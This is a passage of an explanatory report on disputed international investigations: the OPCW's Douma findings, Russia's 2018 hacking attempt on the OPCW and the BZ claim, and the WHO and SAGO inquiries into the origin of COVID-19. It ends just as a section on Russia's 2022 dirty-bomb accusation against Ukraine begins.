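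The models also help to explain where the bodies lay. Families were in the basement sheltering from the bombing. Residents of Eastern Ghouta had learned to climb to higher floors in a gas attack because chlorine sinks, but here the source was on the roof. Arias told the Security Council that the basement and the upper floors were both "lethal places to stay", UN News reported. As for the theory that rebels had brought in the bodies, the IIT saw no wounds on them in the videos, and their stiffness in the early hours of 8 April was consistent with death the previous evening.

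The IIT therefore has a reasonable explanation for the sudden collapse that had puzzled the toxicologists in 2018, but it never mentions their advice. It attributes the contorted limbs to seizures from lack of oxygen. It lists constricted pupils, a classic sign of nerve agent exposure, among the symptoms without explaining why chlorine would cause them. It concedes that none of the symptoms is unique to chlorine. The gas models rest on the assumption that the roof cylinder had released chlorine, so they can show that the gas would have been enough to kill everyone but can't confirm that chlorine was present.

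### Did the cylinders fall?

The IIT's ballistics expert used the damage to estimate how fast each cylinder had hit the concrete. A second expert then simulated almost 80,000 falls to find which release heights and angles would produce such impacts.

| | Roof of the apartment building | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Hole in the concrete | 66 by 50 cm, with the cylinder's nose in it | 166 by 105 cm, not directly above the bed |
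| Valve | Sheared off, so the gas escaped quickly | Largely intact, so the gas leaked slowly |
| People affected | 43 dead, dozens more injured | Mild symptoms in the first people to arrive; the building was empty |
| Estimated impact | 55 metres per second, nose down | 50 to 60 metres per second, almost flat |
| Estimated height of drop | At least 175 metres | From about 140 to under 1,000 metres |

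Henderson had assumed a drop of at least 500 metres, but the IIT's experts pointed out that he gave no reason for this figure. His argument about the roof fails as he made it, because if a cylinder falling from 500 metres would have gone right through and this one did not, the obvious inference is that it fell from lower down.

The IIT inferred from the damage that the helicopters flew low, and it cites no record of their altitude on the evening of the Douma attack. Russia says that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, for fear of ground fire. The IIT itself had suggested in its first report, on a daytime attack in 2017, that helicopters could reduce the danger by flying at about 4,000 metres. The team replied that the Douma attack came after sunset and that an anti-aircraft missile system the rebels had once captured was no longer in use.

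The IIT's munitions specialists also disagreed with Henderson about the shell. They saw no shell fragments in the photographs, and the marks on the walls did not fit an explosion at the hole. The soot came from a fire that someone lit in the room below after the attack, reportedly to clear the gas. These findings answer Henderson's objection, although they are based on photographs because the specialists could not visit the site.

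With its metal frame, the bedroom cylinder was originally about 167.5 centimetres long, slightly longer than the hole in the ceiling. The impact crushed the tail fins and shortened it to roughly 150 centimetres, so it could have fitted through with enough room for the valve.

The team's account of how the cylinder reached the bed is less satisfying. The team proposes that the cylinder lost most of its speed in the ceiling, hit the floor, bounced and rolled over in the air. Its expert found this "conceivable", and the team notes in its report that the bed was as unlikely a place to land as any other in the room. This refutes Henderson's claim that no set of circumstances could have put the cylinder there, but it is not positive evidence that the cylinder took this path.

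The IIT had better evidence against the idea that someone placed the cylinders by hand. The paint on the roof cylinder bore a grid of scratches that matched a metal mesh on the terrace, as if the cylinder had struck the mesh at speed. Each cylinder weighed almost 300 kilograms with its frame and had fins 75 centimetres across. Rebels would have had to haul two of them up several flights of stairs during heavy shelling, unnoticed. Throwing one from the taller building next to the bedroom would not have worked either, because in tests a replica dropped from 16 metres failed to break through reinforced concrete.

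Three engineering reports that the FFM commissioned are still unpublished. The IIT summarises them and says that all three attribute the hole in the roof to the cylinder, but outsiders cannot check the calculations.

### Whose helicopter?

According to flight observers' records, five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters took off from Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres from Douma, between 19:00 and 19:23. Observers saw five helicopters circling over the town between 19:10 and 19:38. Fourteen witnesses put the attack in the same half-hour. The simulations predict an almost flat impact, like the one above the bedroom, if a crew pushes a cylinder tail-first out of the back of a slow aircraft. The metal frames resembled those from the earlier chlorine attacks on Ltamenah and Saraqib.

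Both Syria and Russia flew this type of helicopter over Eastern Ghouta. The IIT attributed the attack to Syria because it had credible information that the Syrian air force had assigned seven such helicopters to the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit based at Dumayr, and because it had no conclusive sign that the helicopters over Douma belonged to anyone else. Neither country gave the team flight logs. Two sources said Syrian officers at the base had discussed using chlorine that evening, but the IIT could not corroborate this and did not rely on it. The team also could not establish who gave the order, or whether one helicopter dropped both cylinders.

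The IIT found "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders and that the chlorine had killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The evidence comfortably meets that standard. It answers most of Henderson's engineering points and the chemist's main one. But the IIT did not look into how managers edited the interim report or why the FFM left out the toxicologists' doubts, and critics kept the dispute going.

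### Witnesses after Assad

The staging theory also relied on testimony from Douma residents. In April 2018 Russia brought hospital workers and other residents to The Hague, where they told reporters that there had been no chemical attack. In 2023 the OPCW wrote that it had reliable indications from several sources that medics and rescuers who knew about the incident had been threatened, though it drew no conclusions from this about who was responsible.

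Within weeks of Assad's fall in December 2024, medics who had treated casualties that night told Agence France-Presse that they had given false testimony under pressure. They said Syrian security officers had summoned them to Damascus after the attack and made them deny that it had involved chemicals. One said he was told that the officers knew where his family lived.

Former rebels now govern Syria, so witnesses may again feel some pressure to say what the authorities want to hear. Even so, the new statements are consistent with the threats the OPCW described while Assad was still in power, and they remove much of the local testimony that nothing had happened. They cannot settle the dispute over the cylinders, because medics in a basement hospital could not have seen where the cylinders came from.

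## Hacking and disinformation aimed at the inspectors

On 13 April 2018, six days after the attack on Douma, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russians preparing to break into the OPCW's computer network from a car beside its headquarters in The Hague. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cast doubt on the OPCW's tests of a nerve agent used in England. He cited a result from a Swiss laboratory that the four men had planned to visit.

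### The Salisbury poisoning

The nerve agent had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury on 4 March. British government scientists at Porton Down identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to test the samples independently. Inspectors visited Salisbury from 19 to 23 March and four designated laboratories analysed the samples, according to the UK government's *British Ambassador to Russia briefing on the Salisbury attack* (2018).

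On 12 April the OPCW published a short summary that confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW did not say where the chemical had come from or who had used it. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack, L'Orient Today reported.

### Four officers in The Hague

The Dutch defence minister told parliament about the operation in a letter dated 4 October 2018, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*. It identified the four men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. American prosecutors charged them and three other GRU officers the same day. The *Indictment*, in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, describes the trip in detail.

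The men flew in on 10 April with diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy official escorted them through customs. They took rooms next to the OPCW and rented a car. They parked it beside the grounds with hacking equipment in the boot, which was running when Dutch officers intervened. The men left the equipment behind, and the Netherlands escorted them out of the country that day. One of them had kept a receipt for a taxi ride from a street behind a GRU building in Moscow to the airport.

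They also had train tickets to Bern for 17 April. Data on one officer's equipment showed online searches for the Spiez Laboratory, a designated laboratory near Bern. The prosecutors said it had analysed the Salisbury agent. The Swiss intelligence service confirmed that it had worked on the case with the Dutch and the British, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Spies Suspected in Plot Against Swiss Chemical Lab, Media Reports* (2018).

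GRU hackers had also tried to break into the OPCW's computers from Russia. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* lists one attempt in April and another in May, when hackers posing as Swiss federal authorities emailed OPCW staff.

| April 2018 | The Russian team | Salisbury and Douma |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | | Chlorine attack on Douma |
| 9 | An officer looks up the Spiez Laboratory | |
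| 10 | The team flies to the Netherlands | Syria asks the OPCW to investigate Douma |
| 12 | | The OPCW publishes its Salisbury summary |
| 13 | Dutch officers stop the team and expel it | |
| 14 | | Inspectors enter Syria; Lavrov makes his claim about Spiez |
| 17 | Date on the train tickets to Bern | |
| 18 | | The OPCW answers Lavrov |

It is unclear what the men wanted. The OPCW had released its main Salisbury finding on 12 April, so they could hardly have been after that on 13 April. But the laboratories' full analyses were still confidential, and the Douma investigation was just beginning. Dutch officials said a link to Salisbury was not clear, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018). British officials quoted by PoliticsHome thought the GRU might have wanted to discredit the investigation, based on its past record.

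### Russia's denial

Russia's Foreign Ministry called the Dutch accusation an "orchestrated act of propaganda". According to TASS's *Russian Foreign Ministry comments on cyber attack accusations against Moscow* (2018), the ministry believed Western governments were preparing the political ground for a meeting on 9 October. At that meeting, OPCW members were due to discuss funding for the new team that would assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia considered the team illegal.

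Four days later the ministry said, in a statement also reported by TASS, that the men were technical experts on a "completely open and routine business trip" and that their equipment was for testing the computer security of Russian embassies. It called their diplomatic passports and escort from the airport normal practice. DW's *Russia denies Dutch OPCW hacking claims* (2018) reports Lavrov as saying that the men had made no secret of their arrival and that it all "looked like a misunderstanding".

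The ministry had a point about timing, since the Dutch, British and American governments coordinated their announcements and waited almost six months to make them. But that is irrelevant to what the men were doing in April. An embassy security check would explain the passports, and perhaps the tickets to Bern, where Russia has an embassy, but not why the equipment was running next to the OPCW or why an officer was looking up a chemical laboratory. The American charges are still only accusations, as the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* acknowledges. But Russia accepted that the men and the equipment were its, so the dispute is only about their purpose.

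### How a control sample became "BZ"

Lavrov told a foreign policy conference on 14 April that he had confidential information from Spiez. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ and its precursors in the Salisbury samples. BZ is a drug that causes confusion and incapacitates people for up to several days. Lavrov said the United States, Britain and other NATO members had stocked it, and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever had. He asked why the OPCW had left BZ out of its report.

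Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, answered on 18 April in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The OPCW's own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ, known as 3Q, into a control sample for the designated laboratories. Two of them found the 3Q and reported it, as they should have. The 3Q had "nothing to do with the samples" inspectors had collected in Salisbury.

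Lavrov was therefore probably right that a laboratory had reported a chemical connected with BZ. He was wrong to say that the chemical came from Salisbury. His question about the missing result was reasonable for anyone who had seen only the public summary, but Üzümcü said the full report included the result, and the OPCW had sent that report to all its member states.

The claim had other faults. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, an arms control analyst's commentary, points out that Lavrov called BZ a nerve agent, which it is not, and that the Soviet Union had its own variant of BZ, Substance 78. In the same speech, Lavrov confirmed that the laboratory had found A-234, a Novichok, and even real traces of BZ would not have explained away that finding.

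None of the governments has shown how Lavrov learned of the 3Q result. The team in The Hague cannot have got it from Spiez, because the Dutch expelled its members four days before their train was due to leave.

### Why the answer took four days

Spiez responded on Twitter the same day, saying only that it had no doubt Porton Down had identified Novichok. Tsoy noted in The Insider that the laboratory did not mention BZ. Two days later, Spiez's spokesperson explained in TASS's *Swiss Spiez Laboratory ‘bound to OPCW for confidentiality’, says spokesperson* that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. The OPCW had also refused a Russian request to say which laboratories had tested the Salisbury samples.

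The OPCW keeps the laboratories' names secret and, for the same reason, does not give governments their full analyses. The tickets to Bern suggest this caution was justified, though secrecy had not kept the GRU from identifying Spiez. According to The Trench, the Swiss foreign ministry had all but named the laboratory in March.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay. The OPCW could have said on the first day that the 3Q was its own, without naming any laboratory. But its policy was not to argue with member states in public, even when they criticised its work. Üzümcü restated that policy at the start of the Council meeting and explained the control sample at the end. By then Russian media, officials and social media accounts had taken up the BZ story. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that, the day after Üzümcü's explanation, Russia's Foreign Ministry was still sceptical of the OPCW's investigation.

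### Theft, doubt and intimidation

Hackers may want to learn an investigation's findings early so that their government can prepare a response. The clearest example is the hacking of international sports bodies that were investigating state-sponsored doping in Russia. According to the Pennsylvania indictment, the GRU hacked the computers of at least four officials at the IAAF, the governing body of athletics, in January 2017, three weeks before the IAAF was due to recommend whether to readmit Russia. Around the same time, the GRU took more than 100 documents on the doping investigation, including evidence, from an official at FIFA, football's governing body. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence, one of the four men caught in The Hague had also targeted Malaysia's investigation into the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

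Hackers can also use stolen files to plant doubt. From September 2016 a supposed group of activists, the Fancy Bears' Hack Team, published private records of about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. Many showed that an athlete had official permission to take a banned medicine. The US Department of Justice says the GRU ran the group, altered some of the documents and contacted about 186 reporters to publicise them. As with the BZ claim, the leaks misrepresented genuine information, in this case by presenting medical exemptions as evidence of cheating. Prosecutors traced the athletes' records to a theft, but nobody has publicly linked Lavrov's information to hacking.

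Intimidation is harder to establish. The prosecutors listed retaliation against anti-doping officials among the GRU's goals, and publishing officials' private emails would serve that purpose. In November 2012 the IAEA acknowledged that hackers had posted contact details of experts who worked with it, taken from an old server. The hackers urged those experts to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities, which pressured individuals more directly than anything alleged in The Hague.

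The aim of such attacks is often unknown. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO said that about 450 of its active email addresses and passwords had leaked online. The OPCW reported a rise in cyberattacks from early 2018, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* (2018). In October 2020 the United States charged six more GRU officers with a series of attacks, including one on an international organisation investigating the nerve agent, RFE/RL reported.

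The unit behind the operation in The Hague is probably still active. Security researchers call its hackers APT28. The Hacker News' *APT28-Linked HOOKEDGE Backdoor Targets European Government and Diplomatic Organizations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company Recorded Future linked them with moderate confidence to new attacks on European governments and diplomatic bodies, though this is not evidence of a new attack on inspectors.

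### Measuring a campaign

Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020) studied online campaigns against the White Helmets, the rescue organisation that Syria and Russia accused of staging the Douma attack. In *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, they looked for Twitter accounts that behaved too similarly to be acting independently. Some of these accounts were in small groups that repeatedly posted the same text. Others belonged to what the researchers called "news website factories", in which dozens of accounts spread the same stories from several sites at the same time.

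A related study, *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), describes one way to find such groups. Its data, collected with English and Arabic keywords, covered 11,669 accounts. The researchers excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets, since a few shared retweets could easily be a coincidence, and looked for groups among the rest that repeatedly retweeted the same messages.

This method can show that accounts are coordinated, but not that they are lying or that a government is paying them. In a different set of tweets, the largest group that the same study found suspicious on one day was 404 accounts that had sent messages through an app campaigning for stricter American gun laws. Many of those people may just have agreed with the campaign. Counting retweets also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about the White Helmets, and neither study measured attacks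 on the OPCW itself.

### Campaigns and honest critics

A disinformation campaign can also repeat criticism made in good faith. Russia promoted the objections of the two dissenting Douma inspectors, but one had first complained inside the OPCW, and the other, Henderson, set out calculations that other engineers could check. Lavrov, by contrast, gave his audience nothing to check and left out the fact that explained the result.

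The BZ claim may not have begun as a deliberate lie. The Trench describes it as a suspected but unconfirmed attempt to sow confusion, and Lavrov may have seen only a fragment of the laboratory's results. That excuse no longer held after 18 April, when the OPCW explained where the 3Q came from.

Russia's statement on the hacking mixed a weak explanation of the men's trip with a serious legal objection to letting the OPCW assign blame, an objection that 23 other states had supported in the June vote. Inspectors have to answer an objection like that on its merits, whoever repeats it. The OPCW left some of the Douma dissenters' questions unanswered, so Russia could go on raising them.

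## COVID-19: the World Health Organization and a contested origin

COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019 and killed at least 20 million people, by WHO's estimate. WHO confirmed within days that the outbreak was real and declared an international emergency within a month. It has never established how the virus, SARS-CoV-2, first infected people. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have at least some rights of entry under treaties, but WHO has none, and most of the missing evidence is in China.

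### From a web notice to an emergency

When WHO receives unofficial reports of a possibly serious outbreak, it asks the government to verify them. Many governments miss the 24-hour deadline for replying. The Pan American Health Organization found that 66% of replies in 2022 arrived in 24 to 48 hours (PAHO, 2023).

On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China came across a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and repeated the request the next day. China's reply, which was late but not unusually so, came on 3 January and reported 44 cases.

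The content of China's reports was a bigger problem, because WHO had no means of checking it. On 14 January WHO announced on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of the virus passing between people. China confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January, the day WHO staff began a two-day visit to Wuhan. By then WHO depended less on China's reports. Chinese scientists had published the virus's full genome on 11 January, so laboratories elsewhere could test travellers, and Thailand had already found a case. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) notes that at least partial sequences may have existed in December.

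WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to call the outbreak an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reconvened the committee and declared the emergency on 30 January. Fewer than 100 cases were known outside China at the time, as Tedros recalled in a briefing published by WHO (2023). An independent panel led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting.

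### The 2009 influenza dispute

WHO both makes and checks the claim when it declares an emergency, and in 2009 critics accused it of exaggerating. In April 2009 it declared an emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, and in June it declared a pandemic. The second declaration triggered contracts that some governments had signed to buy vaccine. The illness turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with large stocks of vaccine.

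In June 2010 Paul Flynn, a British member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, reported that WHO's handling of the H1N1 flu pandemic had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. The British Medical Journal revealed the same month that experts who had helped to write WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from drug companies. WHO added to the suspicion by keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret until the pandemic was over.

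In 2011 a review committee under the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised the secrecy and conceded much of the complaint about how WHO had used the word "pandemic". It said WHO had failed to take proper account of severity, since a virus could count as a pandemic by spreading widely, however mild it was. The critics had overstated their case too. A later study led by American government scientists put the death toll between about 150,000 and 575,000, many times the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths.

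### A study on agreed terms

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to look for the origin of SARS-CoV-2. Its resolution told WHO "to identify the zoonotic source of the virus", meaning its source in animals, and did not mention laboratories. The quoted wording comes from a WHO release reproduced by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH).

WHO then had to negotiate the study with China. A small WHO team went there in July 2020 to plan it, and the two sides agreed that WHO would choose the international scientists, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO calls for further studies, data on origin of SARS-CoV-2 virus*. The joint team had 34 members, half of them Chinese. The international members reached Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the outbreak began, and stayed 28 days. They spent half of that time in quarantine, so the full team had only 14 days to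 work together, as Thea Fischer, one of its leaders, explained in WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021).

The team examined 174 confirmed cases from December 2019 and found no earlier ones in a search of about 76,000 medical records. It mapped the Huanan seafood market, where many early patients had worked or shopped, and traced some wild-animal sellers' supplies back to farms in other provinces. Chinese researchers had tested tens of thousands of animals around the country, and all the tests were negative. The team concluded that the virus was spreading at the market by early December, but also among people with no connection to it. Doctors at the time had detected only cases with severe pneumonia, so the 174 cases were probably a small, skewed sample.

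The visiting team received much of this evidence already analysed. Team members said that China would not hand over the line-by-line data on the 174 patients, which they could have used to check who had been to the market and when each person fell ill. Tedros confirmed that the team had difficulty getting raw data (McGregor, 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*). Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, complained in a joint statement that the study was "significantly delayed and lacked access to complete, original data and samples".

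### "Extremely unlikely"

The joint team rated four ways the virus could have reached people and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Its main reason, which China Daily's *WHO* (2021) reproduces, was that no laboratory had any record of a closely related virus before December 2019. But that information came from the laboratories themselves. The team had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, where staff gave verbal assurances about safety, but nobody inspected the institute's safety arrangements or audited its records.

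According to Health Policy Watch, team leader Peter Ben Embarek told reporters that the team discussed its ratings until everyone agreed. Consensus gave the Chinese members a veto over the wording. In August 2021 Ben Embarek told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that the two sides had argued about the laboratory theory until shortly before the mission ended. He said the Chinese side had let the report discuss the theory on condition that the team recommended no specific studies of it. This is consistent with his announcement in Wuhan that February, reported by Vice, that the group would not recommend further work on a laboratory origin.

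On the day the report came out, Tedros told member states that he did not think the assessment behind the rating had been extensive enough, and he offered to send specialists to investigate further. UN News (2021) quotes him calling the report "a very important beginning, but it is not the end".

Critics also objected to Peter Daszak, an international member who co-led the work on animals and the environment. He was president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had passed US research grants to the Wuhan institute, so he was helping to judge whether his own partners could have caused the pandemic. Daszak answered on *60 Minutes* that an inquiry into coronaviruses in China needed the people who knew most about them. His knowledge was a reason to interview him at length, but not to give him a share in the verdict. Since the Chinese members also had to agree to the rating, his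 presence may have had little effect on it, but it gave doubters another reason to dismiss the result.

In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Beijing rejected the plan and dismissed WHO's requests for raw data on the earliest cases as political, according to SBS's *WHO seeks experts for pandemic prevention group*. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice-minister of health, objected that the plan treated a Chinese breach of laboratory rules as a leading theory just months after the joint team had all but dismissed it. The complaint had some force, because WHO was reopening a conclusion it had published under its own name, but the original rating was more at fault than the plan to revisit it.

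### The standing group

WHO replaced the joint team with a permanent panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* reported that WHO chose the first 26 members from more than 700 applicants. Six had been on the joint mission, according to Erasmus MC's *WHO unveils new 26-member panel to restart study of the pandemic's origins* (2021). Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They advise WHO on how to investigate any new pathogen, and they assess the evidence on SARS-CoV-2, but they do not organise missions.

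SAGO had 27 members when it published its assessment on 27 June 2025, after 52 meetings. It had no original raw data from any source and worked mainly from published research. Its conclusions differed from the joint team's most sharply on the possibility of a laboratory origin.

| Route into people | Joint team, March 2021 | SAGO, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from bats or another original host | "Possible to likely" | Animal origin best supported, directly or through another species |
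| Through an intermediate animal | "Likely to very likely" | As above, but no such animal identified |
| On frozen products | "Possible" | No evidence for it |
| Accident in a laboratory or during fieldwork | "Extremely unlikely" | Not possible to assess or rule out |
| Engineered virus, followed by an accident | Not rated | Not supported by the evidence |

The best evidence for an animal origin came from swabs of market stalls. Some that tested positive for the virus also contained DNA from wild mammals that can catch it, which shows that such animals had been at those stalls before the authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020. Many early patients with no known link to the market lived near it. None of the 43,850 blood samples donated in Wuhan before December 2019 was reported positive, so the virus had probably not been spreading widely there before then.

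None of this shows that an animal infected the first person. People could have brought the virus to the market and shed it at the same stalls. The sellers' animals were probably gone before anyone could test them, and investigators never systematically sampled the farms that had supplied them. The closest known bat virus, from Laos, shares 96.8% of its genome with SARS-CoV-2, too distant a match to be the direct source. SAGO considered the market an important site of early spread but could not tell whether the first infection happened there.

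SAGO had almost no evidence with which to assess the laboratory theory. WHO had asked China for staff health records, safety documents and audits from the Wuhan institute and the city's disease control centre, and China refused. SAGO found only speculation in favour of an accident, and concluded that it could neither prove nor exclude one without the records. This was a more honest answer than the 2021 joint report's "extremely unlikely", although the evidence on the laboratories had hardly changed. Four of the international scientists who had presented the joint report endorsed SAGO's conclusion: Fischer, John Watson, Elmoubasher Farag and Hung Nguyen-Viet.

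China also withheld 508 virus sequences from patients who fell ill in January and February 2020, and detailed information about the animals on sale in Wuhan. It had released the genetic data from the market swabs only in 2023, and SAGO learned of the data from foreign researchers who had analysed them. The American government also refused to share the data behind its intelligence reports, and Germany replied that its own report was still in preparation. As in Iraq, the governments making accusations kept some of the evidence from the body that was supposed to test those accusations.

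### Dissent inside SAGO

Twenty-three of the 27 members signed the WHO assessment. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked WHO not to list them as authors. A fourth member, Carlos Morel, made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. The assessment gives no reason for any of the four requests. The Cuban scientist Maria Guzman signed but objected in a footnote to evaluating a laboratory incident at all.

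WHO handled this better than the OPCW handled the Douma dissent, because readers could see from the first pages who had declined to sign. But without their reasons, nobody can tell whether those who declined disputed the science or were avoiding trouble with their governments.

Outsiders criticised the report from opposite directions. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes the complaint that the report added "almost nothing" to the work of a few independent investigators. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), scientists who favour an animal origin warn that "false balance" between the theories feeds conspiracy thinking. The published evidence supports their point, as it is much richer for an animal origin than for a laboratory accident. But this is partly because scientists could study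 at least some samples from the market, while nobody independent has studied the laboratories' records. In a WHO release (2025), Tedros kept both theories "on the table".

### Beijing's position

In a White Paper in April 2025, China's government argued that it had received international missions, shared its research and completed its part of the search, and that WHO should now look in other countries, including at laboratories there that work on coronaviruses. It also maintained that the virus had reached Wuhan from abroad on frozen goods. Xinhua's *Global study on COVID-19 origins finds lab origin "extremely unlikely"* (2021) reported that China's team leader, Liang Wannian, had stressed that rating at the end of the joint study, so Beijing considered that WHO had already answered the question of a laboratory origin.

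SAGO agreed that any evidence pointing to laboratories elsewhere deserved a follow-up, but not that the work in China was finished. It found no evidence for the frozen-goods theory, and a Chinese survey gives some reason to doubt it. Researchers tested more than 55 million samples from the country's cold chain in 2020 and 2021 and found the virus in only 1,455, even though it was spreading among people worldwide at the time. However, the survey did not cover late 2019. Reports of infections in Italy, France and Brazil before December 2019 might also have helped China's case, but no outside laboratory has confirmed them. The Italian study found no more positives than one would expect from test errors.

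China's refusals are not evidence of an accident. American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that Chinese officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak. They thought China was obstructive partly because it was unsure where an investigation might lead and was frustrated by foreign political pressure. A government that does not know what its laboratories' records contain may not want outsiders to read them first. But China cannot clear the laboratories as long as it refuses.

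### Washington's position

The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents an accident in Wuhan as the true origin of the virus. Its first argument is that the virus has a feature "not found in nature". This is probably the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. SAGO pointed out that similar sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses, although none of SARS-CoV-2's known close relatives has one. The White House also argues that all cases go back to a single introduction into humans, but SAGO cited genetic evidence of two introductions.

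The stronger arguments concern the Wuhan institute. The White House accuses it of doing risky virus research with inadequate precautions and says researchers there had COVID-like symptoms in autumn 2019. SAGO could not test either claim without the institute's records. An earlier US government fact sheet had described the symptoms as consistent with either COVID-19 or common seasonal illness. In 2023 the US intelligence agencies reported that they had no direct evidence of a safety incident or of the virus in a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic.

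The White House's final argument is that "if there was evidence of a natural origin it would have already surfaced". This would be persuasive if someone had properly searched the supply farms in early 2020 and found nothing. The same reasoning would count against a laboratory accident, since proof of that has not surfaced either.

American agencies have never agreed on the virus's origin. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards an animal origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it favoured a laboratory origin with "low confidence". It has not published its assessment, so SAGO could not review it. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) describes how the argument revived in July 2026, when the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious diseases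 institute, became public.

### New rules and an American exit

WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, in force for most countries since September 2025, created a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely, or be at high risk of doing so, and must threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption. This largely answers the old complaint about 2009, because a mild virus should no longer qualify just by reaching many countries. The amendments would have helped the origins inquiry much less, because WHO still has no right to enter a laboratory, a market or a farm.

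The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, calling them a threat to its sovereignty. It left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 as a main reason. Axios' *Long-awaited WHO-China report inconclusive on coronavirus origins* (2021) recounts that Trump had started the same process in 2020, when his administration accused the agency of being beholden to China. President Joe Biden cancelled that withdrawal before it took effect. WHO can still ask Washington for the intelligence behind its claims, but the United States is no longer a member and has already announced its conclusion about the virus's origin.

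In April 2026 WHO proposed 24 members for SAGO's second term, which runs until 2028. WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) lists eight who had signed the 2025 assessment and two who work at American universities. Nobody on the list works in mainland China or Russia, though one member is based in Hong Kong. The new group may agree more easily, but it will have fewer contacts in China, which holds the records it needs.

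WHO's members are also negotiating a system for sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as part of a pandemic treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025. They had not finished in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). The system is meant for future pandemics and would not oblige China to release the 508 sequences from early 2020.

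## Ukraine, 2022: checking Russia's dirty-bomb claim

In October 2022, eight months after invading Ukraine, Russia told Western governments that Ukraine was about to set off a dirty bomb on its own territory and blame Russia. Ukraine denied it and, unlike China over the origin of COVID-19, asked for international inspections. Eleven days after Russia's first warning, the IAEA reported that it had inspected three sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. The inspectors could not rule out a dirty bomb elsewhere in Ukraine, but they found nothing to support the accusation Russia had made.

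### An old accusation

A dirty bomb is an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. The blast scatters the material without setting off a nuclear chain reaction, so it contaminates an area but causes far less destruction than a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium is poorly suited to a dirty bomb because it is only weakly radioactive, unlike substances such as caesium-137, which hospitals and factories use in sealed capsules.

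The United States and the Soviet Union tested radiological weapons after the Second World War, and Iraq tested primitive ones during its war with Iran. All three gave them up, and no country has used one in war, according to *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions* (Goldenberg and Potter, 2022). Goldenberg and Potter trace the story of a Ukrainian dirty bomb to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, which published pictures of the supposed weapon on 4 February 2022. A Ukrainian news agency replied that the pictures showed a home-made bomb with a radiation meter on top, and that their text contained mistakes a native speaker would be unlikely to make.

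Russian state media took up the story around the time of the invasion. DFRLab's *Kremlin media used claims of Ukraine creating a dirty bomb* (2022) records that the state outlet RIA accused Ukraine of "almost creating" a dirty bomb after Russian troops seized Chernobyl. On 6 March several Russian news agencies published the accusation in nearly identical words, all citing the same unnamed official. Goldenberg and Potter thought the story was meant for Russians, because Moscow hardly mentioned it abroad.

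### Six days in October

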